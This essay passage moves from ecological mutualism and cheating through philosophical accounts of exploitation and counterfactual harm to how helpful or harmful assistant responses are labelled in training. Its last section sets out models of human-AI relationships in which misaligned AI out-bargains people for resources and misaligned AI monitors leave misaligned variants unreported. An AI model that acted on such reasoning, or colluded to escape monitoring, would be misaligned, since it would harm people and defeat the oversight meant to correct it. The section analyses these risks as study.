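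The argument is weaker for partners that can live apart. Six and Klepzig expect sign changes among fungi that associate loosely with beetles and that beetles pick up from sources other than their parents. They also describe a grass whose resident fungus helps it produce more offspring in dry places but not in wet ones, and can reduce its growth when certain other microbes are present. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, a 2024 review, identifies the number of partners as another cause. A plant needs only so many ants to be fully protected, but the burden of hosting them keeps growing with their number, so a colony that recruits too many workers can do the plant more harm than good.

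Recent models also allow changes in both directions. In *Context-dependent coexistence of social parasites* (2026), guest ants always eat their host's fungus but also defend the colony against raiders. The guests are net parasites where raiders are rare but can be net mutualists where raiders are more common. *From friend to foe and back* (2025) models evolution over many generations and finds transitions in both directions, depending partly on how well hosts can initially tell good partners from bad. In another 2025 model, *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability*, many lineages pass through parasitism before settling into mutualism, but on 8% of the simulated landscapes the outcome keeps moving between the two. These models show what could happen under their assumptions but don't measure how often it does.

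The two sides are partly measuring different things. An experimenter who keeps two species together finds out how each affects the other in that environment. A field ecologist sees the partnerships that remain after others have ended. *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* (Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2018) attributes the loss of root partnerships to plants taking up other partners or other ways of getting nutrients. If so, a low rate of parasitism in nature may depend on plants having alternatives, and it would not show that a fixed label is safe where one party cannot leave or does not notice the harm.

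### When a poor partner is a cheat

Ecologists disagreed about cheating partly because they used the word in different ways. Many applied it to any partner that gave less or took more than others. Jones, Friesen and colleagues (2015), in *Cheaters must prosper*, proposed a definition based on fitness. A cheat must do better than the average member of its own population, and its partner must do worse than the average member of the partner's population:

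$$w_{\text{cheat}} > \bar w_{\text{own population}} \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{partner}} < \bar w_{\text{partner's population}}$$

Here $w$ is an individual's fitness and $\bar w$ is the average for a population. The definition includes the cheat's own success because researchers studied cheats out of fear that they would spread and destroy the mutualism. A bacterium that gives its host little but also reproduces poorly poses no such threat. Jones and colleagues reviewed several of the best-studied mutualisms and found many poor partners but very little fitness data showing that any were cheats. By this standard, a cleaner fish's bite counts as cheating only if researchers can show its effect on the fitness of both fish.

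In Michigan State University's *It's not cheating unless a species gets hurt*, Friesen accepts that cheating may be widespread but says earlier studies had not proved it. Jones adds that "cheating" implies unfairness, which is hard to judge when species trade different things. The team considered telling ecologists to stop using the word, but decided this was impractical and defined it instead.

Their definition also separates cheating from parasitism. Suppose a plant makes 10 seeds without bacteria, 30 with an average strain and 20 with a strain that reproduces unusually well. The last strain is a cheat because the plant makes fewer seeds with it than with an average strain. But the plant still makes twice as many seeds as it would without bacteria, so the interaction is a mutualism. Two people could therefore agree on all the seed counts and still label this strain differently, one as "exploiting"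 and the other as "helping".

### What varies less than the outcome

The direction in which an interaction changes can be more consistent than its sign. Neighbouring plants compete for water and light, but they can also shelter each other. *Global shifts towards positive species interactions with increasing environmental stress*, a meta-analysis, found that plants' effects on each other generally become more helpful or less harmful as conditions get harsher. In a few cases stress made no difference, but it never shifted the effects towards competition. An ecologist could therefore predict the direction of change without knowing whether the effect starts as a benefit or a harm.

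Mutualisms as a whole don't follow such a simple pattern. Hoeksema and Bruna describe bean plants that formed 70% fewer root nodules when short of water, and those nodules supplied nitrogen at a 90% lower rate per gram. Stress reduced the help in this case, perhaps because it damaged the partnership.

Many biologists explain the persistence of mutualisms by how hosts treat their partners. The best-studied hosts are legumes such as peas. *Balancing mutualism* (Madhavan et al., 2026) describes how legumes house bacteria called rhizobia in root nodules, where the bacteria supply nitrogen as ammonia and receive carbon. *Evolution of manipulative microbial behaviors* (Klein et al., 2022) distinguishes two ways the plant can favour better strains. In *partner choice*, the plant directs resources to better strains before they start supplying nitrogen. In *sanctions*, it gives less to poor strains,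 or more to good ones, after nodules have formed. Neither term implies that the plant intends anything.

*Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (2024) compares these controls to a series of sieves. Chemical signals between root and bacteria first exclude incompatible strains. The plant then keeps the bacteria in separate nodules and cells, so it can limit the growth of some without starving the rest. Biologists have also documented sanctions against less helpful mycorrhizal fungi and fig wasps (Denison and Muller, 2022).

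Controls like these can prevent a sign change. A legume needs rhizobia less in nitrogen-rich soil, and models predict that the bacteria will become parasites there if the plant cannot control them. A plant that can control them forms fewer nodules instead. Its rule, to invest less in rhizobia when nitrogen is easy to get, can stay the same across soils. The plant can follow this rule by responding to its nitrogen supply, but a biologist who wants to label the interaction has to grow another plant without the bacteria for comparison.

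These controls also vary. Klein and colleagues caution that hosts do not always reward better partners with higher fitness. *Genetic variation in host selectivity* (2026) compared two legume hosts and found that both favoured beneficial strains in their large nodules, but one did so less effectively. Moran, Caspers and colleagues reviewed 95 papers in *Shifts between cooperation and antagonism driven by individual variation* and pointed out that natural selection maintains partner choice only while there are some bad partners to avoid, because a host would gain nothing from being selective if every partner were good.

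An interaction can also be stable at one level but not another. Researchers analyzed hundreds of genomes from *Bradyrhizobium*, a group of rhizobia, and found that the genes for supplying nitrogen sit on pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and are reshuffled. This makes individual partnerships unstable but helps the wider symbiosis between legumes and these bacteria persist.

Biologists also ask how closely the partners' fitness rises and falls together. A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring needs its host to reproduce, so harming the host usually harms the symbiont too. One that spreads between unrelated hosts can do well while its current host does badly, unless the host can cut it off. Six and Klepzig report that symbionts inherited from parents tend towards mutualism, while those acquired elsewhere are more often harmful. This is only a tendency, since the aphids with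 inherited bacteria still had fewer offspring than those without when there were no wasps. In the essay example, the schoolboy's loss reduces the company's income only if he, or someone paying for him, notices and cancels.

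## Helped or harmed compared with what?

Biologists can tell whether a root fungus helps a grass in a particular soil by growing some of the grass without it. The grass grown without the fungus is the *baseline*, the situation they compare the outcome with to decide whether the fungus helped or harmed. People often have several reasonable baselines, so the same exchange can count as help against one baseline and harm against another, even if nothing in the surroundings changes.

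### Exploitation that benefits both sides

A hiker lost in the desert has run out of water, and a man with a spare bottle charges her $1,000 for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses this case to separate two baselines. The first is no sale, which economists who model bargaining call the disagreement point. Compared with that, both of them gain, since he has $1,000 for a bottle he hardly needed and she is alive. The second is a sale at a fair price, and compared with that she has lost almost $1,000. Most philosophers who write about exploitation, in the sense of taking unfair advantage, think he can exploit her even though she gains.

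The political scientist Alan Wertheimer wrote *Exploitation* (1996) mainly about deals like this one, which benefit both sides and to which both consent. Many earlier discussions had concentrated on people who harm or coerce their victims, where the harm or coercion may already explain what is wrong. Wertheimer's cases show that "helping" and "exploiting" are not opposite ends of one scale. Whether a deal leaves someone better off and whether its terms are fair are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers occur:

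| | Fair terms | Unfair terms |
|---|---|---|
| Better off than with no deal | water at the usual price | water at $1,000 |
| Worse off than with no deal | shares bought at the market price, which then fall | forced labour |

The museum writer from the essay example could end up in the same position as the hiker. Suppose the company that sells the assistant can tell that her website goes live in an hour and charges her fifty times the usual price. She might still be glad to pay. The essay helps her and the company takes advantage of her in the same exchange, so a judge who has to choose between "helping" and "exploiting" will leave out something true.

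To apply the second label, a judge needs some idea of a fair price. Wertheimer uses the price the goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side is under undue pressure or knows much more than the other. In such a market, a second water seller in the desert would soon undercut the first. John Locke had a similar idea in 1661. He thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. But he allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town close to famine than in a town with normal supplies, provided people could afford it. He could accept the higher corn price because it came from a shortage affecting every buyer in the town, rather than from one buyer's desperation. Locke therefore applied the same rule in both cases, even though he judged the high prices differently.

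Checking whether the two sides split the gains equally would be a simpler test, but it gives the wrong answer in the desert case. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, the sale creates gains of about $1 million and the seller gets only 0.1% of them, so by this test the hiker is exploiting the seller.

Another difficulty for Wertheimer's account is that unequal knowledge and pressure are not always unfair. Professors earn a living from knowing more than their students. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would, and few people would think the seller has wronged her. If a thief took her lunch, or if she is starving, the higher price looks worse. Separating these cases requires a view about which pressures are unjust, and a hypothetical market doesn't supply one.

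Philosophers disagree about whether exploitation depends on what put the person under pressure. Hillel Steiner argues that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, so a very low wage is exploitative only if someone has wrongly cut off the worker's alternatives. Matt Zwolinski objects that a rescuer who demands everything a stranded hiker owns exploits her even if her own bad planning stranded her. Two judges could therefore agree about the rescue, its price and how the hiker got stranded, and still label the deal differently.

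It is also unclear whether exploitation is wrong when it benefits both sides. After a hurricane, a man drives into the disaster area and sells generators at inflated prices. His customers agree to pay, and they are better off than if he had stayed at home, which nobody would usually blame him for doing. The *nonworseness claim* is that a consensual deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal, provided that it harms no third party and the seller had a right not to deal. Most philosophers who study exploitation doubt the claim. But someone who accepts it need not excuse the seller, and could instead conclude that staying at home is worse than people think. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that the consent in many textbook cases is probably valid, and that if valid consent can make a deal permissible, many exploitative deals are not wrong.

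This matters for training because a developer can penalize exploitation without penalizing neglect. Suppose judges mark down every response that takes advantage of a user in trouble, but not refusals. In the desert case, the highest-scoring policy is then to sell no water. If the label is meant to protect the hiker, the data also need to record that leaving her without water is worse for her than overcharging her.

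### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an act harms a person overall if she would have been better off without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) turn this definition into a formula in *Counterfactual harm*. Their opening example is a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A risky treatment cures 80% and kills 20%.

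| Out of 100 patients | Mild treatment | Risky treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |
| Live either way | 50 | 40 |
| Die either way | 20 | 10 |
| Total survivors | 80 | 80 |

Both treatments save 80 patients in 100, but doctors prefer the mild one because it never kills a patient who would have recovered without it.

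To measure the difference, let $a$ be the act, $x$ the context, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the value of that outcome to the person affected. Let $\bar a$ be a *default action*, here giving no treatment, and $y^*$ an outcome that might have followed from it. For outcomes that can be listed, like living or dying, the harm and benefit are:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

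$$b(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(a,x,y) - U(\bar a,x,y^*)\}$$

Each formula compares what happened with what would probably have happened under the default, given the actual outcome. The harm formula counts only the cases in which the default would have been better, and the benefit formula only those in which it would have been worse. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the mild treatment has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while the risky treatment has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the average improvement over the default, which is 0.3 for both treatments.

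An ecologist's plus or minus sign corresponds to that average improvement. If the patients were plants, both treatments would get the same plus sign, which would not show the ten extra deaths separately from the net effect.

Those ten deaths are also hard to find in the data, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. A trial would show that 50 in 100 patients survive untreated and 80 in 100 survive with the risky treatment. The figure of ten is right only if the treatment is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered without it and patients who would have died. If it killed only patients who would have died anyway, it would harm nobody by this definition, and if it killed only patients who would have recovered, it would harm 20 in 100. The survival rates are the same in all three cases, so a judge who knew every result of the trial still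 couldn't tell which deaths to label "harmed".

A system with a suitable causal model can take harm into account by maximizing $U - \lambda h$, where $\lambda$ sets how much extra weight harm gets. Any positive $\lambda$ favours the mild treatment. Richens and colleagues also applied this method to a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat lower than the one that most reduces symptoms on average cut expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how each patient would have done without the drug, which we cannot confirm from trial averages.

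### A theorem about scores that ignore what would have happened

Most training objectives score what happened. Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if it has the form $J(a,x,y)$, which scores an act, its context and its outcome, with no term for what would otherwise have happened. They count learned reward models as factual objectives. They call an act *strictly harmful* if some other act would do at least as well for the user on average and cause less expected harm. By that definition, the risky treatment is strictly harmful when the mild one is available.

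The main theorem applies if the outcome matters enough to the user, meaning that for the default and at least two other acts, the best result of any one is better than the worst result of any other. Then, for every factual objective, some change in how acts affect outcomes can make maximizing that objective result in a strictly harmful act. This holds even if the system retrains after the change.

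For example, suppose that judges comparing the two treatments notice the problem and give an especially low score to any death after the risky one. A system trained on their scores correctly prescribes the mild one. Then a new strain of the disease swaps the two drugs' effects, so the formerly mild drug now cures 80% of patients and kills 20%, while the other cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Survival is still 80% with either drug. But the scores still penalize deaths after the formerly risky drug, so the system keeps prescribing the one that is now dangerous. Retraining on new patients doesn't help, because the mistake is in the scores.

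Telling the system more about each patient doesn't solve the problem either, since $J$ already takes the context $x$ as an input. Even the user's own utility is not a safe objective, because it rates the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues prove that maximizing $U - \lambda h$ with a positive $\lambda$ avoids strictly harmful acts in every environment. But that requires a correct causal model of each environment, which is much more than a set of labels provides.

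The theorem shows that at least one damaging change exists for each objective, but not that such changes are common or likely. Even if the theorem holds, a reward model could behave well under every change that actually occurs, and the extra harm from a damaging change could be tiny.

The verdict also depends on the default. Suppose the risky treatment is standard at a hospital, so the judge uses it as the default instead of no treatment. Of every 100 patients given the mild treatment, 20 will die. If patients' responses to the two treatments are independent, the risky one would have saved 80% of those, or 16. Another 16 will live who would have died under the risky one. The two treatments have the same survival rate, but the mild one now has an expected harm of 0.16 and the risky one has none, so only the mild one counts as harmful.

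### Choosing the default

Richens and colleagues do not give a general method for choosing the default. They think claims about harm usually imply one, and in their examples it often depends on what someone had a duty to do. If a doctor who should give the mild treatment gives nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is the treatment, so the doctor's inaction did harm. If a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm. The difference in duty changes the label, even though the inaction and the death are the same.

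Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. In their definition, an act harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome leaves the person below the default level.
2. The act, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues apply it to a customer who decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where a waiter's income depends heavily on tips, the default is that he gets one, so the customer harms him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer does not harm him. The customer's action and the tip's value to the waiter are the same in both cases, so only the default can account for the difference. They see this flexibility as an advantage because it shows exactly where people disagree about harm.

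The main reason for their second condition is that simple counterfactual comparisons give the wrong answer when there is a backup cause. In one of their examples, a man dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so by the simple comparison it did not harm him. Their test holds fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him. Given that fact, he would have lived without the heart attack, so the heart attack harmed him.

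The schoolboy may well be in this position. If the assistant had refused to write his essay, he might have got one from a rival company's assistant within a minute. If harming him means leaving him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither company harms him when the other would have supplied the essay anyway. Under the causal account, we can still say that the assistant he used caused his loss, which seems closer to the truth.

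Richens and colleagues can also get the right answer about backup causes by measuring harm along selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who is free to choose the paths can tailor the answer. In reply, Richens and colleagues argue that Beckers and colleagues' causal account finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning in a river while an officer stands on the bank. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays put and the second sniper kills the soldier. The officer could not have saved him. But if the test holds fixed that the first sniper did not fire, a rescue would have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Both objections seem fair, and a developer who adopted either definition would have to accept some odd labels.

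Whether an act counts as harm can depend on the available alternatives as well as the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a woman who breaks a drowning swimmer's arm while pulling her from a river. If the only other option was to let the swimmer drown, the rescue did no harm. If the rescuer could have pulled her out uninjured, the rescue did harm when the default is getting out unhurt, but not when the default is drowning. New alternatives can therefore change the label on an old act. Before OpenAI introduced study mode, a judge might have compared a finished essay with a refusal. Now the judge can also compare it with a guided lesson, which makes the same essay look worse.

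A company also has to judge an assistant's effect on many users at once. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), by the same three researchers, extends their definition to amounts of harm. They argue that adding up each person's harm, weighted by its probability, is not always the right way to measure the total. So even a developer who could label every conversation correctly would have to decide how to combine the labels.

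### Labelling outcomes, acts or aims

So far the labels have mostly described outcomes, but a label can also describe an act or an aim. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that suits almost everyone, and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. The outcome was harmful, but the doctor aimed to help and acted reasonably given what they could have known. Beckers and colleagues use a case like this to argue that someone can do the right thing and still cause harm.

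Aims look like the most promising place to put a stable label, because an aim can stay the same while its effects vary. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), give a precise definition. A figure in their model has a *reward*, a number that measures how well things are going for it. A helper's reward rises with the other's expected reward, and a hinderer's falls:

$$R_{\text{self}} = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{other}}] - \text{cost of acting}$$

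The weight $\rho$ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer, and the definition doesn't depend on any particular act. To help another figure reach a flower, a helper might push the figure, clear a boulder out of its way or step aside. A hinderer can also push the figure.

The researchers tested whether people judge helping in this way. Twenty adults watched short animations in which a large figure and a small one moved around a maze containing a flower and a tree. After each clip, they chose whether the large figure wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or was trying to help or hinder the small one. The clips came from 24 scenarios, each cut off at four different points. The researchers compared these choices with the predictions of two models. An aim-based model inferred the goal that best explained the figures' movements. A cue-based model used ten visual measurements, such as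 the distance between the figures, and weighted them to fit the participants' answers.

The aim-based model matched people's judgements better than the cue-based model on both helping (correlations of 0.86 and 0.67) and hindering (0.81 and 0.66). The cue-based model was slightly better at recognizing when the large figure just wanted the flower or the tree. It did much worse in unfamiliar settings. Its correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to scenarios without a movable boulder and tested it on scenarios with one, and was 0.36 when they did the reverse. The definition of helping was the same in both settings, but the visual signs of it were different.

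This is some evidence that a label for aims can carry over to contexts where a label for visible behaviour fails. The evidence is limited because the study was small and measured agreement with people's impressions, not whether anyone was better off. The comparison was also not entirely even, because the researchers chose the aim-based model's range of settings to fit the same scenarios and reported the transfer test only for the cue-based model.

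Judging an aim also takes the right evidence. In one scenario, the large figure passes over both the flower and the tree, so for several frames it could want either object or be trying to affect the small figure. Its aim becomes clear only when it blocks the small figure's path, so a judge who saw only the earlier frames would have to guess.

Exploitation has no obvious place on this scale. The man selling water in the desert doesn't want the hiker to suffer, so his $\rho$ is not negative. He may just want money and give her wellbeing no weight, but the same could be true of a shopkeeper who sells water at the normal price. To tell them apart, a judge has to look at the terms of the sale. Some philosophers do include the exploiter's state of mind. Benjamin Ferguson argues that a person exploits someone only if he gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that his gains wrong the other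 person. The words "ought to" cover people like slaveholders who convinced themselves that slavery was natural and so didn't believe they were doing wrong, despite plenty of evidence that they were.

Labelling aims keeps the label the same even when the outcome changes from benefit to harm. The doctor was trying to help both the patients who recovered and the one who had the allergic reaction, so "helping" is correct every time, even though one patient was harmed. In Ullman's model, aims and outcomes usually match because the figures know exactly how their world works. The researchers also told the participants that the figures had complete knowledge of the maze. A helper that is wrong about its surroundings, or about what the other figure wants, can do harm while trying to help.

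The schoolboy's case adds another problem, because an assistant that aims to help him must aim to serve a particular wish or interest of his. If $R_{\text{other}}$ represents his wish to hand in an essay tonight, the assistant writes it for him, but if it represents his interest in learning to write, the assistant asks him what he thinks caused the war. Both assistants have a positive $\rho$, so people who disagree about whether writing the essay helps him will now disagree about what $R_{\text{other}}$ should represent.

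An act label may suit this case better if it is based on what the assistant knew or could easily have found out. Writing the essay without asking is then reasonable if the user has said that it is for her museum's website, but less reasonable if the user has mentioned his teacher, whether or not his writing eventually suffers. Bad luck doesn't change such a label, and a judge can apply it without following the boy for a year. But the label still varies with context, and the judge still has to decide how much an assistant ought to find out.

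### Where the analogy with ecology holds

The analogy works best when outcomes are compared with having no partner at all. Growing a yeast strain alone is like asking how the hiker would have fared without the seller, and both results depend on the surroundings. The economist John Roemer's theory of exploitation resembles a biologist's removal experiment. He proposed that one group exploits another if the second would be better off, and the first worse off, were the second to withdraw from society with a certain share of society's assets. Medieval serfs count as exploited if they would have lived better without a lord after leaving with their own land and labour. For workers under capitalism, Roemer assumes they would leave with an equal share of society's property.

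Roemer has to decide what people are entitled to take with them when they withdraw, and the verdict depends on that decision. A biologist who puts yeast in a separate flask doesn't face this question. Roemer also found that the withdrawal test was not enough to identify exploitation. In a counterexample by the philosopher Jon Elster, a puritan community works hard only because it enjoys looking down on its idle neighbours. The two groups don't trade, but the neighbours would be better off withdrawing with an equal share of all property, and the puritans would then be worse off. It would be strange to say that the puritans exploit them. Roemer therefore added that the exploiting group must dominate the other, though he admitted that he had no clear account of domination.

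The biologists' definition of a cheat is closer to the idea of an unfair deal. Like the hiker, a plant with a cheating strain of bacteria can still gain from its partner, but less than it would from an average strain. But the average deal may itself be unfair. If every water seller in the desert charged $1,000, they could all be exploiting the hiker even though none offered her a worse deal than average.

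Fitness also leaves out much of what people care about in how others treat them. Vrousalis, a philosopher who defends an account based on domination, groups theories of exploitation by their explanation of why it is wrong: a loss of wellbeing or mutual advantage, an injury to someone's dignity or rights, or a loss of freedom. A fitness measurement covers at most the first of these. Suppose two patients receive the risky treatment and both recover. One knew the odds and chose it, while a doctor gave it to the other without telling her. A biologist who measured only their survival would record the same benefit for both.

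## Models of when a human-AI relationship stops benefiting humans

A biologist can grow a plant without its fungus to see how the plant does alone. Researchers who apply the theory of mutualism to people and AI can't remove AI from the world in the same way, so they have built mathematical models. The results below follow from the modellers' assumptions, and none is an observation of a real relationship turning from benefit to harm.

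*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other and that their relationship will therefore stay good for both. The economics writer Noah Smith, for example, argues that most people may still find well-paid work even if AI is better at every task, because the total amount of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that being needed guarantees people less than it seems to.

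### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

The argument depends on two comparisons. The *no-interaction baseline* is how well each party would do without the other, which for people means life before AI. The disagreement point is what each would get if bargaining failed. For the hiker in the desert these are the same, because refusing the deal leaves her where she would have been without the seller. But an AI that fails to reach an agreement with people still exists. It might fight them or outbid them for land, energy and materials, so refusing a bad deal may not take people back to life before AI.

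In the model, people get a share $x$ of the world's resources and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

$$u_H(x) = 1 - e^{-sx}$$

where $s$ measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and $s = 1$, which gives a baseline payoff $b_H$ of about 0.63. In Mohseni's illustrations AI raises $s$ to 3, so people can match their old payoff with a third of the resources. Call that share $x_h$. If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction $\delta$ of their old payoff, so their disagreement point is $d_H = (1-\delta)\,b_H$.

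The AI's output per unit of resources is its capability, $\kappa$. It reaches full output only if people get at least a share $\bar{x}$, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. Otherwise it produces only a fraction $\theta$ of that output. This fraction is its *independence*: 0 if it can do nothing without people, and 1 if it doesn't need them. The AI's payoff is a weighted average of its own output $G$ and people's payoff:

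$$u_A(x) = (1-\alpha)\,G(x) + \alpha\,u_H(x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the AI's *alignment*. At $\alpha = 0$, the AI gives people resources only in exchange for what they supply. Mohseni assumes only that AI systems act as if they had goals, and makes no claim about what goes on inside them.

The two sides settle on the share that maximizes

$$\big(u_H(x) - d_H\big)^{1-p}\,\big(u_A(x) - d_A\big)^{p}$$

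where $d_A$ is the AI's disagreement point and $p$ is its bargaining power, which covers advantages such as patience and speed. People's disagreement point appears in this formula, but their life before AI does not. Here is what the formula gives for an AI that depends on people completely and cares nothing for them ($\theta = 0$, $\alpha = 0$), if a breakdown would cost people half their old payoff and $\bar{x}$ is 5%:

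| Situation | People's share of resources | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100% | 0.63 |
| Bargaining fails | – | 0.32 |
| Agreement with a weak bargainer ($p = 0.15$) | 72% | 0.88 |
| Agreement with a strong bargainer ($p = 0.85$) | 24% | 0.51 |

People accept the last deal because 0.51 is better than 0.32. Nobody fights and both sides gain from agreeing, but people are worse off than before AI existed. As $p$ approaches 1, their payoff falls to 0.32, even though the AI still can't produce anything without them.

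### What keeps people above the baseline

If the AI doesn't care about people, some division of resources can leave both sides better off than without each other only if

$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x},\, x_h)$$

People's cooperation adds a fraction $1-\theta$ of the AI's full output, so the AI never gains by giving up more than that share of resources. People need at least $x_h$, so $x_h$ has to be less than $1-\theta$. With the numbers above, this means $\theta$ has to be below two-thirds. Capability doesn't affect the condition because doubling $\kappa$ doubles the AI's output both with people's help and without it.

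This condition makes a good deal possible, but whether people get one depends on bargaining power. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition held in 62.3% of them, but without any alignment, the actual agreement benefited both sides in only 36.8%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges chosen, so they aren't probabilities.

People would also have leverage if they could destroy part of the AI's output. An AI that stood to lose a fraction $\gamma$ of its output would give up a share of up to $1 - \theta + \gamma$. Threats alone could keep people as well off as before, but the relationship would not be a mutualism, because the AI would do better without people. A fixed amount of damage also becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output as that output grows.

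Competition between AI systems for human partners raises people's share, but only up to $1-\theta$. If an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups of people, those groups undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, might therefore do well while most people do badly.

Once the AI needs nothing from people and they cannot threaten it, only its concern for them can keep them above the baseline. The alignment required is at least

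$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + b_H}$$

With $x_h$ at one-third, the required alignment is 0.35 when $\kappa = 1$ and 0.98 when $\kappa = 100$. The exact values mean little because they depend on the units for the two payoffs. But if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people, the requirement approaches perfect alignment. Mohseni calls this condition the premise of insatiable goals. An AI whose goal can be satisfied might need much less alignment.

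### Assumptions and objections

The theorems don't show that AI will stop needing people. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, its independence and bargaining power grow, a breakdown harms people more, and the damage people can do to AI shrinks relative to its output. Mohseni also assumes insatiable goals. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's dependence on people need not end.

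One objection is that very unequal partnerships can last in biology. Cells have kept their mitochondria, which descend from bacteria, and people have kept livestock. Mohseni answers that the stronger partner in such cases either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring a pathway that made the mitochondrion unnecessary, and most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. If people survived as livestock do, the AI would set the conditions they lived under.

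Others object that AI may make the economy so large that people need only a tiny part of it. Mohseni agrees that a tiny part could then satisfy them, but argues that an AI that doesn't care about people would still lose output on everything it left them. Growth weakens the claim that alignment must be nearly perfect. If resources become more productive in human hands as fast as AI becomes more capable, the required degree of alignment stays below a fixed level less than 1.

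An independent AI might also leave people alone. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. Mohseni concedes that if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have, then $\delta = 0$ and people keep their baseline. The end of the mutualism would then leave nobody worse off than before AI.

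Finally, Mohseni argues that laws can't be relied on to protect people regardless of what the AI cares about, because they restrain a strong party only while the consequences of breaking them are bad enough for it. After that, the enforcer would have to be either another AI, whose concern for people then matters, or a constraint inside the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains a tool, $\alpha$ describes how much the people who control it care about everyone else.

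These replies are persuasive about what happens if $\theta$ and $\delta$ rise, but the model contains no data on how far they will rise.

### Competition among AI systems

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an aligned population might not stay aligned. Suppose variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves people a share $x_a$, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned variant with probability $q$ and take away a fraction $\sigma$ of its resources. Mohseni shows that misaligned variants spread if

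$$\sigma q < x_a$$

A sanction is any loss imposed on a misaligned variant, such as customers leaving it or a developer retiring it. Legumes similarly cut off poor strains of bacteria. If aligned variants leave people a third of the resources and a caught variant loses half of its resources to sanctions, monitors have to catch at least two in every three misaligned variants.

It gets harder if the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, because misaligned monitors don't report anyone. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned. The tipping point is then

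$$1 - \frac{1/3}{0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.26$$

Misaligned variants die out if they make up less than about 26% of the population and take over if they make up more.

After the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection probably favours AI systems over humans, Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) called for a formal model in place of verbal arguments. Lo and Zhao (2026) provide one in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They use "aligned" to describe behaviour, whereas Mohseni uses it to describe what an AI cares about. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share weights and infrastructure. Each system either does something useful for people, which uses up a fraction $c$ of the resources it could have spent on replicating, or keeps all of those resources.

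Helping is usually a reproductive loss, but with probability $p$ in each generation, a failure hits the whole lineage and people choose which systems to restore. If they prefer systems that helped them, helping works like insurance. When people offer restoration but no other reward, selection favours this share of helpful actions (or zero, if the formula is negative):

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

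Here $s$ is the accuracy of people's choices, not productivity as before. People restore a helpful system with probability $s$ and a selfish one with probability $1-s$. The ratio $h_A/h_H$ compares the lineage's ability to restore itself with people's ability to restore it.

Suppose failures happen in 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a system's resources. Even if people choose perfectly and the lineage cannot restore itself, only 20% of actions are helpful. That share falls to zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, even if people still choose perfectly. It is also zero if people choose with less than about 86% accuracy, no matter how much the lineage depends on them. People could get more help by also rewarding helpful systems in normal times, and if those rewards make up for the resources used in helping, selection favours systems that always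 help.

In this model, depending on humans is not enough to keep AI lineages helping them, because when one lineage makes humanity richer, people can more easily restore every lineage, including those that did nothing. People may also stop choosing accurately which systems to restore. Those who check which systems deserve it use their own time and resources, while everyone may benefit, so selection among humans can remove the people who check.

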